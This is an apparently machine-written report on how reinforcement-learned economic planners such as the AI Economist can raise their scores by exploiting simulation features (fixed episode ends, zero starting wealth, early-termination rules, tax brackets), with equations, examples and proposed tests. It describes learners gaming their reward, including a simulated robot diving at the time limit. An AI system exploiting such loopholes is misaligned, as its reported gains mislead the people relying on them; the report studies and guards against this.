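# Simulation artifacts exploited by reinforcement-learned economic planners

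## How a learned tax planner is trained and what counts as an artifact

A learned economic planner is a computer program that sets taxes or other rules in a simulated economy and improves its choices by trial and error. The simulated people usually learn too, adjusting how much they work, what they trade and when they earn. Researchers build such systems because governments can run few experiments with real tax codes, and because the equations of optimal tax theory become very hard to solve once people trade with one another over many years.

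The best-documented planner is the AI Economist, from Salesforce's research arm. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described a first version in *The AI Economist* (2020) and published the revised system in a journal, also under the title *The AI Economist* (2022). They reported that both versions achieved higher social welfare than standard tax policies in the same simulation. It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from taxation. Unlike a real economy, a simulated one stops at a fixed step, takes place on a grid of squares, and has only a handful of people. A planner can raise its score by exploiting these features, and economists then learn nothing about taxes from the schedule it arrives at.

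Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, define an artefact as a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption the modeller wrongly thinks is irrelevant. Accessory assumptions are those a programmer adds to get a working simulation, such as representing space as square patches. They distinguish artefacts from errors, where the code does something other than its author believes, so code that runs exactly as intended can still produce an artefact.

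### Reinforcement learning at two levels

In reinforcement learning, a program observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It repeats this many times within an episode, which is one run of the simulation from reset to end. The rule that turns observations into actions is the program's policy, and in the AI Economist each policy is a neural network. After each batch of experience, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. Later rewards count for less in this total. The AI Economist multiplies them by 0.998 for each step of delay, so a reward 500 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

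The simulation has two kinds of learner. The agents are the simulated people, and each maximises its own utility given the tax rates. The planner sets those rates to maximise social welfare given how the agents respond. The planner's problem contains the agents' problem, because the welfare a tax schedule produces depends on how the agents work under it. Every change in the rates also changes which actions benefit the agents most, so the planner and the agents must each learn while the other's behaviour is changing.

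Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, write this down as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and the followers then respond. The leader's move φ fixes the tax rules. An "oracle", their word for any procedure that finds the agents' equilibrium behaviour, returns the behaviour π that follows from φ. The solution is the move with the highest expected payoff u₀ for the leader once the agents have responded:

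φ* ∈ argmax over φ of E[u₀(φ, π)], with π drawn from oracle(φ)

In the AI Economist, φ stands for the weights of the planner's network, which takes in economic data and outputs tax rates. Partly trained agents replace the oracle, and a training curriculum lets them adapt to random taxes before the planner starts to optimise.

The training algorithm uses the planner's actions and the rewards that followed them, but it has no information about why a reward was high. Suppose one tax schedule raises welfare because it encourages trade, and another because the episode ends before some cost falls due. Both produce a higher reward, so training makes both more likely. This follows from the algorithm's design. Zheng and colleagues list as an advantage of their framework that learners need no prior knowledge of the simulation and can discover its structure by interacting with it. The structure they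 discover includes any features the programmers added for convenience.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the problem to a difference between two research traditions. Econometricians treat a model as a set of restrictions that data could refute, while reinforcement-learning researchers treat it as a simulator they can run as many million times as their computing budget allows. Rawat calls the second view "simulator omnipotence" and names the reliance on accurate simulators as one of the limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved.

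### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

The AI Economist's main test bed is a grid world named Gather-Trade-Build, where agents move around, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. Building a house uses one unit of wood and one of stone and earns the agent between 10 and 30 coins. The exact amount is the agent's build-skill, which differs between agents and stays constant through the episode. Agents trade through a continuous double auction, a market in which anyone can post an offer to buy or sell at any time, here at whole-number prices from 0 to 10 coins. The agents come to specialise without being instructed to. Those with low build-skill gather and sell materials, and those with high build-skill buy materials and build.

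The settings in the table come from the journal paper and from the parameter lists in the preprint by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), *The AI Economist*.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Episode | 1,000 steps |
| Tax year | 100 steps, so 10 per episode |
| Agents and map | 4 agents on 25 × 25 squares, or 10 agents on 40 × 40 |
| Coins at the start | 0 |
| Labour cost | 0.21 to move or gather, 0.05 to trade, 2.1 to build |
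| Lower limits of the seven brackets | 0, 9, 39, 84, 160, 204 and 510 coins |
| Rates open to the planner | 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points |

At the start of each tax year the planner picks one marginal rate for each bracket, that is, the share it will take of every coin earned within that range. The bracket limits never move. When the year ends, the simulation takes each agent's income z to be the change in its coins since the year began and charges the tax T(z). An agent who earned 50 coins has 9 of them in the lowest bracket, 30 in the next and 11 in the one after, and so owes

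T(50) = 9τ₁ + 30τ₂ + 11τ₃

where τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are the three rates. The simulation then pays all the revenue back in equal shares, one to each agent, whatever the agent paid in. No money leaves the economy and none goes to public services.

### Utility, welfare and the baselines

An agent's utility at step t rises with its coins C and falls with the labour L that it has accumulated since the start of the episode:

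u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23

The reward at each step is the change in this quantity. Because of the exponent η, each additional coin adds less utility than the one before. A coin adds about 0.35 to the utility of an agent who holds 100 coins and about 0.20 to that of an agent who holds 1,000. The published values imply that a house that pays 10 coins stops being worth the effort once its builder owns about 880 coins, if only the labour of building is counted. A marginal tax rate of 50% lowers that limit to about 40 coins, ignoring anything the builder gets back through redistribution.

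For the planner Zheng and colleagues use two measures of social welfare and train a separate planner on each. Inverse-income-weighted utility is a weighted average of the agents' utilities in which each agent's weight is proportional to 1/C, so that the poor count for more. The other measure is equality times productivity. Productivity is the sum of all coins. Equality is

eq = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × gini

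where N is the number of agents and the Gini index is the usual measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone holds the same amount and 0 if one agent holds everything.

In a constructed example of the two measures, three agents hold 100 coins each and a fourth holds 500. The Gini index is 0.375, equality is 0.5 and productivity is 800, so the product of equality and productivity is 400. If heavier taxes cut total output to 600 coins but spread them evenly, the product rises to 600, and a planner trained on this measure would earn a higher reward even though output fell by a quarter. Under inverse-income weighting, each of the three poorer agents in the original economy has a weight of about 0.31 and the rich one has a weight of about 0.06.

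The 2022 paper compares the learned planner's welfare score with those of three baselines. The free market has no taxes. The US-style schedule has fixed rates that rise with income, adapted from the 2018 federal income tax for single filers. The most serious comparison is the Saez tax, which computes marginal rates from a formula the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. The formula uses the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which is the percentage change in income when the share people keep after tax changes by one percent. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of elasticities in each scenario and kept the one that gave the Saez tax its best welfare. This favored the Saez tax, but it also fitted the tax to the simulation.

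### The result of 2022

Before turning to Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues tested their method in a much simpler economy where the optimal tax is known from theory. A hundred agents each choose once how much to work, and no agent's choice affects another's. The learned planner's tax schedule closely matched the Saez schedule, with no statistically significant difference in welfare. The test shows that two-level training can find a known optimum. It provides little evidence about artifacts, because this one-decision economy has no map or sequence of tax years to exploit.

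In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the planner beat the Saez tax by more than 8% on inverse-income-weighted utility and by more than 12% on equality times productivity. The first preprint reported a 16% gain in the trade-off between equality and productivity, using an earlier version of the system. The 8% and 12% figures, from 2022, are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds, and the differences are statistically significant. All ten runs used the same episode length and tax brackets, so the significance test rules out a lucky run but doesn't show whether the gain depends on those settings.

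Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions are "not meant to be applied in the real world", and the 2021 preprint carries a similar disclaimer. The simulation has few agents and is not grounded in real-world data, and they ask for future policies that are robust to the gap between simulation and reality. But they also draw an economic lesson, that the Saez tax is suboptimal in dynamic economies because it ignores how people's decisions affect each other. They have some direct evidence for this mechanism. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the most skilled agent buys fewer materials, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although neither ever reaches that bracket. The interaction therefore occurs within the simulation, but the experiment does not show how much of the 8% or 12% gain comes from it rather than from other sources. Rawat calls the result "suggestive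 rather than decisive", partly because the ranking depends on the choice of welfare measure and on the absence of responses that the simulated agents cannot make.

Zheng and colleagues say the framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships found in past data break down when policy changes, because people adapt. The framework does meet that objection for behaviour inside the simulation, because its agents relearn their behaviour under each new tax. But the agents also adapt to the grid and the 1,000-step limit, so their adaptation does not protect against artifacts and may help to create them.

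### Gain, artifact and two tests

Let s stand for one setting of the simulation, such as the length of the episode, and let W(p, s) be the social welfare measured under tax policy p after the agents have adapted to it. The planner's gain is

G(s) = W(planner, s) − W(baseline, s)

The headline figures from 2022 are gains of this kind, expressed as a percentage of welfare under the Saez tax. Percentages are safer than raw differences when the setting itself changes the scale. For example, a longer episode gives everyone more time to earn, which alone could increase the raw difference.

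Suppose the setting s has no counterpart in the modelled economy. An artifact is a gain, or part of a gain, that disappears when s is changed to another value s′. A policy insight is a gain that remains after such changes and can be traced to an economic mechanism the model is meant to represent. The second condition is needed because a gain that remains may still depend on some other setting that nobody thought to vary.

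There are two ways to measure G(s′). In a frozen test, the experimenter keeps the planner's learned policy fixed, lets the agents readapt under s′, and measures the gain again. In a retrained test, the planner and the agents learn from scratch under s′, and the experimenter retunes the baselines, which for the Saez tax means searching again for the best elasticity. The experimenter then compares the new gain and learned policy with the originals.

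In a hypothetical example, suppose the baseline scores 100 and the planner 112 in episodes of exactly 1,000 steps. In a frozen test with episodes that end at an unpredictable step, the baseline still scores 100, but the planner scores 103. Nine of the planner's twelve extra points depended on the fixed ending, and the other three may reflect an insight. Now suppose a planner retrained under the unpredictable ending scores 111. It may have found a sound policy that the original planner missed, or it may have found another weakness in the simulator. The size of the gain doesn't show which, so researchers running a retrained test also have to examine the policies.

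The definition depends on whether a setting has a counterpart in the modelled economy, which takes judgement to decide. The last step of the episode is an easy case because no real economy ends on a date that everyone knows in advance. Rawat describes a different model in which simulated households spend their wealth just before the episode ends, pushing interest rates up and wages down.

Annual taxation is harder to classify, because real governments tax income by the year and real taxpayers move income from one year to the next, but the simulations model this crudely. In Gather-Trade-Build, a year is an arbitrary 100 steps. *LLM Economist* (2025), which uses language models as both planner and workers, sets the tax year at 128 steps so that workers can finish adapting before the rates change, a reason based on training rather than tax law. A gain that depends on one particular length of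 year is an artifact of the crude modelling, even though tax years are real.

This report covers simulation settings with no real-world counterpart and crudely modelled institutions, not errors in the theory of behaviour. Zheng and colleagues assume rational agents who maximise their utility. If people respond to taxes out of habit or misunderstanding, a schedule that works in the simulation may fail in practice. Changing the episode or the map would not reveal this problem, so the evidence has to come from people. In the first preprint's experiment with paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a learned tax policy matched the Saez tax on the trade-off between equality and productivity and did better on inverse-income-weighted welfare.

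### Later systems

Researchers still use worlds much like Gather-Trade-Build, which is several years old. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a tax planner with four agents on a 25 × 25 map and scores it after 1,000 steps by multiplying equality by productivity. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) applies the leader-and-follower approach to a tax game with several groups.

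Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced the learned network with a language model that proposes a policy, receives the outcome and proposes another. Their most useful finding for the study of artifacts concerns the older system, the AI Economist. They replaced everything its planner observes in Gather-Trade-Build with a constant, over three seeds, and its performance did not suffer. They conclude that the best tax rates in that world can be static. If so, the gain over the Saez tax does not depend on adjusting rates to the state of the economy, and a fixed list of seven rates, which is far easier to examine than a neural network, might do as well. However, they kept the planner's original architecture, whose recurrent memory can in principle keep track of time even when its inputs never change.

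The business-cycle models are closer to mainstream macroeconomics. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places learning households in a real business cycle model, a standard account of how output, saving and work fluctuate, and reproduces textbook results as special cases. Training took up to a few hours. Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *JaxMARL-BC*, cut that to seconds, 75 to 724 times faster than the reference implementation, with up to 200,000 households that each learn independently. This speed matters for retrained tests, which require a new round of training for every setting and seed. In the AI Economist, one round took about a billion steps.

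## How the start and end of an episode reward the planner

Gather-Trade-Build starts every agent with no coins and stops at a fixed step, and both features affect the planner's reward. Few experiments have tested these effects directly, but the published equations are enough to calculate the incentives exactly. Experiments on other reinforcement-learning problems show how learners respond to similar incentives.

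### What the planner's reward adds up to

At each step Zheng and colleagues reward the planner with the change in social welfare since the previous step, r_t = swf_t − swf_{t−1}. Training maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, with a discount factor γ of 0.998 and a horizon H of 1,000 steps. In that sum each welfare level appears twice. It has a plus sign in the reward for its own step and a minus sign in the reward for the next step, where discounting has shrunk it by one more factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

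Σ γ^t·r_t (t from 1 to H) = γ^H·swf_H + (1 − γ)·Σ γ^t·swf_t (t from 1 to H − 1) − γ·swf_0

The planner cannot affect the swf_0 term, which is welfare at reset, before anyone has acted. Welfare at each step t from 1 to 999 has a weight of 0.002 × γ^t. No later reward subtracts welfare at the final step, so it keeps the full weight γ^H, which is about 0.135, or 499 times the weight of the step before it.

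In an economy that never ends, the steps from H onwards would also have a combined weight of γ^H, the sum of (1 − γ)(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …). The planner's objective is therefore identical to that of an endless economy that freezes at step 1,000, with everybody's coins and accumulated labour fixed forever. Losing output after step 1,000 does not lower the planner's objective, because the frozen economy produces nothing after that step.

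Rawat instead writes the planner's objective as a discounted sum of welfare levels, Σ γ^t·swf_t. The two versions weight most of the episode similarly but differ sharply at the end. The table, calculated from the two formulas, gives the share of total weight that falls on welfare in selected tax years.

| Tax year | Published reward (changes in welfare) | Sum of welfare levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | 21.0% |
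| 2 | 14.9% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| 9 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 3.5% |

Rebuilding the planner from the survey's equation would change the problem it is trained on, because summing levels implies that the economy vanishes after step 1,000, while the published reward implies that it stays unchanged from then on.

Coins and labour accumulate through the episode, so a coin earned in year 1 still counts at step 1,000, and final welfare is a reasonable summary of the whole run. Weighting the final state heavily becomes a problem when a policy's benefits arrive before the episode ends and its harms arrive afterward.

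### A tax with no aftermath

Consider a constructed example. A heavy tax raises social welfare by 100 units at once, through redistribution, but makes people work less afterwards, so that welfare grows by 1 unit less in every later step. With n steps left in the episode, the planner's net reward, measured from the moment of the tax, is

100 − γ(1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

A tax imposed late in an episode can raise the planner's reward because the episode ends before the tax's slow-growing loss exceeds its initial benefit. The loss is about 417 with 900 steps left and 499 in an endless economy, so the tax is a bad choice in both cases. With 100 steps left, the loss is only about 90, and the benefit exceeds the loss at any point in the last 111 steps. Switching to a sum of welfare levels would not help, since the same tax would then raise the reward in roughly the last 215 steps.

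In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner's decision for year 10 deserves the most attention, because the last redistribution happens at the point in the episode that the objective weights most heavily.

A similar problem arises with the capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth that people already hold. Past saving cannot be undone, so an unexpected levy raises money without discouraging the saving that produced the wealth. If people come to expect another levy, they save less, which gives a government a reason to hold back unless it is in its final period. The learned planner is in its final period in year 10 of every episode, although its powers are weaker than such a government's. It can tax only the year's increase in agents' coins, not their existing stock, and it must set its rates on the first step of the year, when agents can still respond by working less.

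Before year 10, an agent facing a high tax rate can hold on to its materials and build after the new year begins, which is one of the ways agents move income between tax years. Agents can't do this in year 10 because the episode ends with it. A tax in that year is therefore harder to avoid, and by the logic of the Saez formula, a higher rate is justified when taxable income responds less to the rate.

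The Saez baseline cannot exploit the end of an episode. Zheng and colleagues compute its rates from incomes pooled over many episodes and all tax years, with a single elasticity, so the formula treats year 10 the same as year 4. The learned planner can tell the years apart because it observes every agent's coins, which build up over the episode, and its network has a memory. Any welfare it gained by raising rates just before the reset would be an artifact, but would still count towards its lead over the Saez tax.

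No published figure shows whether this happened. The average rates in the 2022 paper cover all ten tax years of 400 episodes, so a jump in the last year would raise each average only slightly. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that a planner did just as well without its observations, which suggests that any effect was small. But even a planner with constant rates would choose their level under an objective that ignores everything after step 1,000, so the end of the episode can distort the rates in every year.

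### What the agents can foresee

The agents' reward has the same form as the planner's, with utility in place of welfare, so they also have reason to behave differently near the end. Utility depends only on coins and labour, so wood and stone left over at step 1,000 add nothing to it, and the labour spent gathering them has lowered it. An agent maximising its utility should stop gathering once too little time remains to sell the materials or build with them. In Gather-Trade-Build this probably affects a small part of the last year, because agents receive the full payment for a house as soon as they build it and no investment takes years to mature.

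The effect can be much larger where people save. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training large populations who see only part of the state of their economy, such as prices but not the distribution of wealth. The households it produced, which Rawat's survey describes, spend their wealth just before the episode ends and so distort interest rates and wages. Households trained without a memory did not show this pattern. The effect was measured without a tax planner, so it arose from the households alone. A planner rewarded in such an economy would face distorted prices and a shrinking stock of wealth in its last periods, and would learn policies suited to them.

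Agents can react to the end of an episode only if they can tell that it is coming. In Gather-Trade-Build, they observe how far the current tax year has advanced but not which year it is. They could infer the year from their recurrent memory or from clues such as the number of houses on the map, but learning to do so may be hard because each round of training uses stretches of only 200 steps, or two tax years. In the 2020 experiment with human players, Zheng and colleagues showed the time remaining in the episode on screen. Human players and simulated agents could therefore behave differently near the end of an episode for reasons unrelated to taxes.

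A late tax can achieve less if agents foresee it, because those who expect high rates in year 10 can sell and build more in year 9, much as savers respond to an expected capital levy. Agents who do not know that the episode ends after year 10 may hold materials back for year 11 and earn less than they could have.

### An economy that starts with nothing

The start of the episode matters mainly for planners trained on inverse-income-weighted utility. This measure weights each agent's utility in proportion to 1/C, where C is the agent's coins. Every agent starts with zero coins, so the weights are initially undefined. Any working program must add a small constant or set a minimum, and that choice affects how strongly the measure responds to the first coins anyone earns.

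The measure remains extreme for some time afterwards. In a constructed example, four agents finish the first tax year with 1, 30, 30 and 100 coins, and the poorest has 93% of the total weight. A flat tax of 10%, paid back in equal shares, leaves the agents with about 5, 31, 31 and 94 coins. If labour is ignored, weighted welfare rises from 1.4 to 7.8. Part of this increase comes from the poorest agent's extra coins, and part from the weights shifting towards the richer agents as the poorest one catches up.

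If each agent has 300 more coins and the same year is repeated with the same incomes, the tax transfers the same amounts, but weighted welfare rises by only about 0.2. The policy raises welfare about thirty times as much in an economy where everyone has just started from zero. Discounting adds to the difference. If the first-year gain of 6.4 lasted through year 2 and then disappeared, it would contribute about 0.95 to the planner's objective, while a gain of 0.2 at the final step contributes about 0.03.

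A planner trained on this measure therefore has a strong incentive to redistribute early. This incentive reflects a real economic idea, that money matters most to people who have almost none. But no country's whole population starts from nothing on the same day, so a gain that comes mostly from the first year or two depends on the reset. If the measure is equality times productivity instead, whatever the planner does in year 1 has little immediate effect on it, because total coins are low at the start and keep the product low.

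### Episodes that end early

Some simulations stop before their step limit when the economy does badly. This gives the planner another incentive if it can influence when the episode ends, because the length of the episode affects how many rewards it collects.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published case, a tax game in which several governments compete for capital and each step is one year. An episode lasts at most 300 steps and ends early if any group's capital runs out or any household's assets turn negative. From step 21 onwards, it also ends if the Gini index in any group exceeds 0.85 for wealth or 0.469 for income.

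Suppose a government earned a reward of 1 at each step. With the published discount factor of 0.995, an episode that ends at step 21 is worth about 20, and a full run of 300 steps is worth about 156. A government whose income Gini reaches 0.47 at step 21 ends the episode and loses nearly seven-eighths of its possible reward, while one that stays at 0.46 loses nothing. Under the reward formula alone, the two Gini levels would earn almost the same reward. A planner trained in this simulation may therefore hold inequality below 0.469 mainly to keep the episode running, and an economist reading its policy could mistake this for a finding about the best level of redistribution.

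The 20 years without an inequality check are a second loophole. Governments choose a policy every ten steps, so their first two decisions fall within this period. Inequality still lowers the reward, but it cannot end the run. A government could let inequality rise well past the limit while building up capital, as long as it brought inequality back down by step 21.

If rewards are negative, the incentive reverses. At −1 per year, a full run totals −156 and a run that ends at step 21 totals only −20, so the planner scores higher by making the economy fail quickly. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) analyse the general problem for tasks such as controlling simulated walking bodies. They prove that when the chance of continuing depends on the policy, adding a constant to every reward adds that constant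 times the probability of survival to the objective. In an episode of fixed length, the constant would not change how policies rank, since every policy would collect it equally often.

In the tax game, the unit of currency affects the government's incentives, even though it has no economic meaning. The government's reward each year is log(Y) × (1 − Gini), where Y is output. Guo and colleagues report output of about 5.4 million, whose natural logarithm is 15.5. If output is counted in millions, the logarithm is 1.7, so surviving another year adds about a ninth as much reward. If it is counted in tens of millions, the logarithm is negative. The government would then gain by ending the episode early, and also by increasing inequality, because a larger Gini index brings a negative reward closer to zero. The published units avoid this problem.

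The households learn too, and their incentives may differ from the government's. Their utility from consumption is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ measures aversion to risk. For any θ above 1, this is negative at every level of consumption, and working lowers utility further. Such households would receive a negative reward every year, so ending the episode early would increase their total reward.

The reported results show no clear sign that any planner exploited these openings. Average income Gini values range from 26% to 37% across the algorithms tested, well below the 46.9% limit, and average wealth Gini values stay below 28%, against a limit of 85%. In an example episode, households trained with the paper's method saved less early on and then settled at a stable rate, with no reported rush to spend at the end. This is consistent with the result on households without memory, because the observations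 listed for this game do not include the year.

In the five-group results, algorithms whose economies survived for less time had higher average annual output. The four algorithms kept their economies running for averages of 300.0, 297.2, 285.4 and 275.9 years, with average annual output of 5.21, 5.29, 5.37 and 5.64 million respectively. Policies that push for output may carry more risk, or the average may look better because it omits the years after a failure. Four algorithms are too few to decide between these explanations, and the two-group results show no such pattern. Comparing output over the same number of years, with failed economies counted as producing nothing after they end, would separate the two explanations.

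### Time limits in other reinforcement-learning problems

Researchers have studied the end of the episode more thoroughly in robotics and games. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) distinguish tasks with a real deadline from tasks where the limit exists only to make training efficient and the learned policy is supposed to work indefinitely. They argue that each kind of task needs its own treatment and that standard practice often provides neither treatment.

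When a deadline is real, the learner should observe the time remaining. Otherwise, situations that look identical to it have different values, and it learns an average that is wrong for all of them. In their simplest example, called Last Moment, the learner can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the very last step. The learner can find this plan only if it observes the remaining time. Otherwise, it can do no better than stay put. The late tax works the same way, because it brings a benefit now and the reset cancels the later penalty.

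The same thing happened in a physical simulation. Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, but only when it could observe the time. The dive gained it extra distance, but it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. This is direct evidence that a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, will find and use the end of an episode. Zheng and colleagues use the same algorithm for both the planner and the agents.

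If the limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend continuing the value estimate at the cut-off. A reinforcement learner usually keeps an estimate v(s) of the total future reward from each situation s. At an ordinary step it judges an action by the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation:

target = r + γ·v(s′)

When an episode ends, standard code drops the second term, the estimated value of what comes next. This is correct if the robot has fallen, but not if the episode has only reached its time limit. Keeping the term at time limits made a large difference. A hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps. In another task, where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, learners trained on 50-step episodes reached far more targets over 1,000 steps when they kept the term.

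An economy belongs in this category because the modeller wants a tax policy for a society that continues after the episode ends. In the AI Economist's objective, the correction would add γ^H times the expected future changes in welfare after step 1,000. The frozen economy is the special case in which that expectation is zero. If a late tax damages future growth, the added term falls and the tax becomes less attractive to the planner. Guo and colleagues treat their 300-step limit as a time limit rather than an economic failure, as the method requires.

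The method may work less well for economies than for robots. A hopping robot is in much the same position at step 200 as at step 20, so the learner already has experience of what comes next. In Gather-Trade-Build, agents accumulate coins, and the wealth they hold at step 1,000 never occurs earlier in an episode. The learner's estimate of what follows is therefore a guess. Pardo and colleagues point out that the method needs reliable predictions and suggest starting episodes from varied states. For a tax simulation, that would mean starting some episodes with agents who are already rich.

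### Checks on the horizon

Researchers can check for end-of-episode effects without new training by reporting tax rates and welfare separately for each of the ten tax years. If rates jump in year 10, or the planner's lead over the baseline appears suddenly at the end, the reset is the likely cause. A lead that grows steadily suggests a lasting effect.

Leaving the final years out of the score is almost as easy. The simulation still runs for ten years, but the comparison with the baseline uses welfare at the end of year 8. This removes the last redistribution from the result but keeps any changes that agents make earlier because they expect the end. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than one from a longer run.

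A frozen test of the horizon runs the economy for 2,000 steps without retraining, keeps tax years at 100 steps, and measures the gain at step 1,000 and at later dates. An artifact would show up as a gain that shrinks after step 1,000, when episodes used to end. The gain could also shrink because the planner's training never included agents with so many coins, and its network responds badly to unfamiliar inputs. Retraining at 2,000 steps helps to distinguish these explanations. If the rise in tax rates moves from year 10 to year 20, the planner is responding to the end of the episode.

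An episode that ends at random has no known end date. With the constant swf_0 that Zheng and colleagues add to the objective, the published reward equals expected welfare at the random stopping time of an economy that stops with probability 0.002 at each step and never runs beyond step 1,000. About 13.5% of runs would reach that limit. Removing it gives the endless economy without any freezing. The experimenter should then stop discounting the rewards, because the random ending already discounts them and using both would make the planner twice as impatient.

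If an episode can end at random in the middle of a tax year, the income earned since the last collection escapes tax, and the fix creates a new artifact. It is better to let episodes end only after tax collection. A chance of about 18% that the episode ends after each year's collection matches the original discounting and gives an average run of five and a half years.

A terminal value is the other way to account for the future. It can be a learned estimate, like the one Pardo and colleagues use. A more transparent option is to continue the simulation for several years after year 10 under one fixed tax schedule, the same for the planner and the baseline, and count the welfare from those years towards both scores. A planner that has left the economy in poor shape then gets a lower score.

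The starting state needs to be varied separately, and experiments with simulated robots suggest that the effect of doing so can be large. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained walking robots from nearly identical starting poses and then tested them from more varied ones. At a moderate level of variation, a two-legged walker scored 199, compared with 1,793 for one trained on the same variation. Results differed between bodies, and a simulated cheetah trained from the narrow range did slightly better than one trained from the varied poses. The equivalent test for a tax planner is to give agents different amounts of money at reset, including amounts typical of year 5, and measure the gain again with and without the first tax year.

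## Fixed tax brackets, coarse rates and the tax year

The AI Economist's planner controls only the seven tax rates. The programmers fixed everything else about the tax, including where each bracket begins, how finely the rates can vary and how long the tax year lasts. Real tax codes also have brackets and tax years, so a policy that exploits them is not automatically an artifact. It is one if the gain depends on exactly where the brackets begin, or on agents that can move income between years far more easily than people can.

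### The bracket formula and the rate grid

The earlier calculation for an income of 50 coins is one case of a general formula. On any income z, Zheng and colleagues charge

T(z) = Σ τⱼ · min(max(z − bⱼ, 0), bⱼ₊₁ − bⱼ), summed over the seven brackets

where bⱼ is the lower limit of bracket j and τⱼ is its marginal rate. The cutoffs, at 9, 39, 84, 160, 204 and 510 coins, come from the US federal schedule for single filers, at a scale of one coin to 1,000 dollars.

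The 5-point steps give the planner 21 possible rates for each bracket, and it can also leave last year's rate unchanged. The 21 rates alone allow about 1.8 billion different schedules. A single step changes an agent's tax by at most 0.45 coins in the lowest bracket, but by up to 15.3 coins in the bracket from 204 to 510 coins, because that bracket is much wider.

The coarse grid of tax rates is more likely to hurt the learned planner than to help it, because only that planner has to use it. The US-style schedule includes rates off the grid, such as 37%, and the Saez formula can return any rate. A planner with continuous rates could still choose every schedule on the grid, so removing the grid cannot lower the best achievable welfare. If the gain disappeared with finer rates, the likely cause would be that good schedules were harder to find during training.

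The brackets may favour the learned planner, even though every policy in the comparison uses the same ones. The Saez formula produces an ideal rate for each level of income, and Zheng and colleagues average those rates over each bracket, which does not necessarily give the best seven rates for these cutoffs. The learned planner optimises the seven rates directly, so some of its lead could come from a better fit to the brackets. Averaging did little harm in the one-step economy, where the learned and Saez schedules matched closely. But that economy has a hundred agents, so one agent's position within a bracket matters much less than it does with four agents.

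*LLM Economist* keeps the same design, with a marginal rate for each bracket.

### The schedule the planner learned

In the four-agent economy, the learned schedule has its highest rates between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The US-style schedule rises with income and the Saez schedule in this economy mostly falls, while the learned schedule does both. In the 2020 version, the planner also set a higher rate above 510 coins than either baseline. A peak in the middle is unusual, but the US had one from 1988 to 1990, when it taxed a middle bracket at 33% and the income above it at 28%.

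Zheng and colleagues counted 16,000 yearly incomes under each tax policy. Under the learned schedule, at least 64% more incomes fell in the bracket from 204 to 510 coins than under the baselines, and 92% fewer fell in the top bracket. Transfers from the most skilled agent to the others were 46% larger, and the low-skilled agents earned 9% more from trading.

Repeated training runs produced similar schedules. Across all the economies that Zheng and colleagues tried, the median distance between two schedules learned in the same economy was 0.15. That is the distance between two schedules that differ by about 6 percentage points in every bracket, slightly more than one step of the grid. The planner is therefore responding to something systematic, but that may be the bracket cutoffs, which were the same in every run.

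Ordinary tax theory explains part of this schedule, although Zheng and colleagues consider the environments too complex for an intuitive explanation of the learned schedules. A simplified version taxes income at 10% up to 39 coins, 50% from 39 to 160 and 10% above that. An agent who earns 300 coins pays 78.4 in tax, or 26% of its income, but keeps 90% of the next coin it earns. The middle band collects the same 60.5 coins from every agent who earns more than 160, however much more they earn. Agents whose income falls inside the band keep only half of each additional coin, so the schedule works best when few incomes fall there, which is more likely with only four agents.

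### How incomes respond to a cutoff

In economics, a kink is an income cutoff where the marginal tax rate (the rate on further income) changes but the tax bill does not jump. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) contrasts this with a notch, where crossing the cutoff adds a lump sum to the bill. The tax schedule in Gather-Trade-Build has kinks but no notches.

Where the rate rises, incomes gather exactly at the cutoff, which economists call bunching. Some people would earn more than the cutoff k if the lower rate t₀ continued, but find the extra work not worthwhile at the higher rate t₁. If everyone's income has the same elasticity e, the people who stop at k are those who would have earned between k and

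k × ((1 − t₀) / (1 − t₁))^e

under the lower rate. In a constructed example, the rate rises from 10% to 50% at 39 coins and the elasticity is 1, close to the 0.87 that Zheng and colleagues estimated in their simulation. Everyone who would have earned between 39 and about 70 coins then earns exactly 39.

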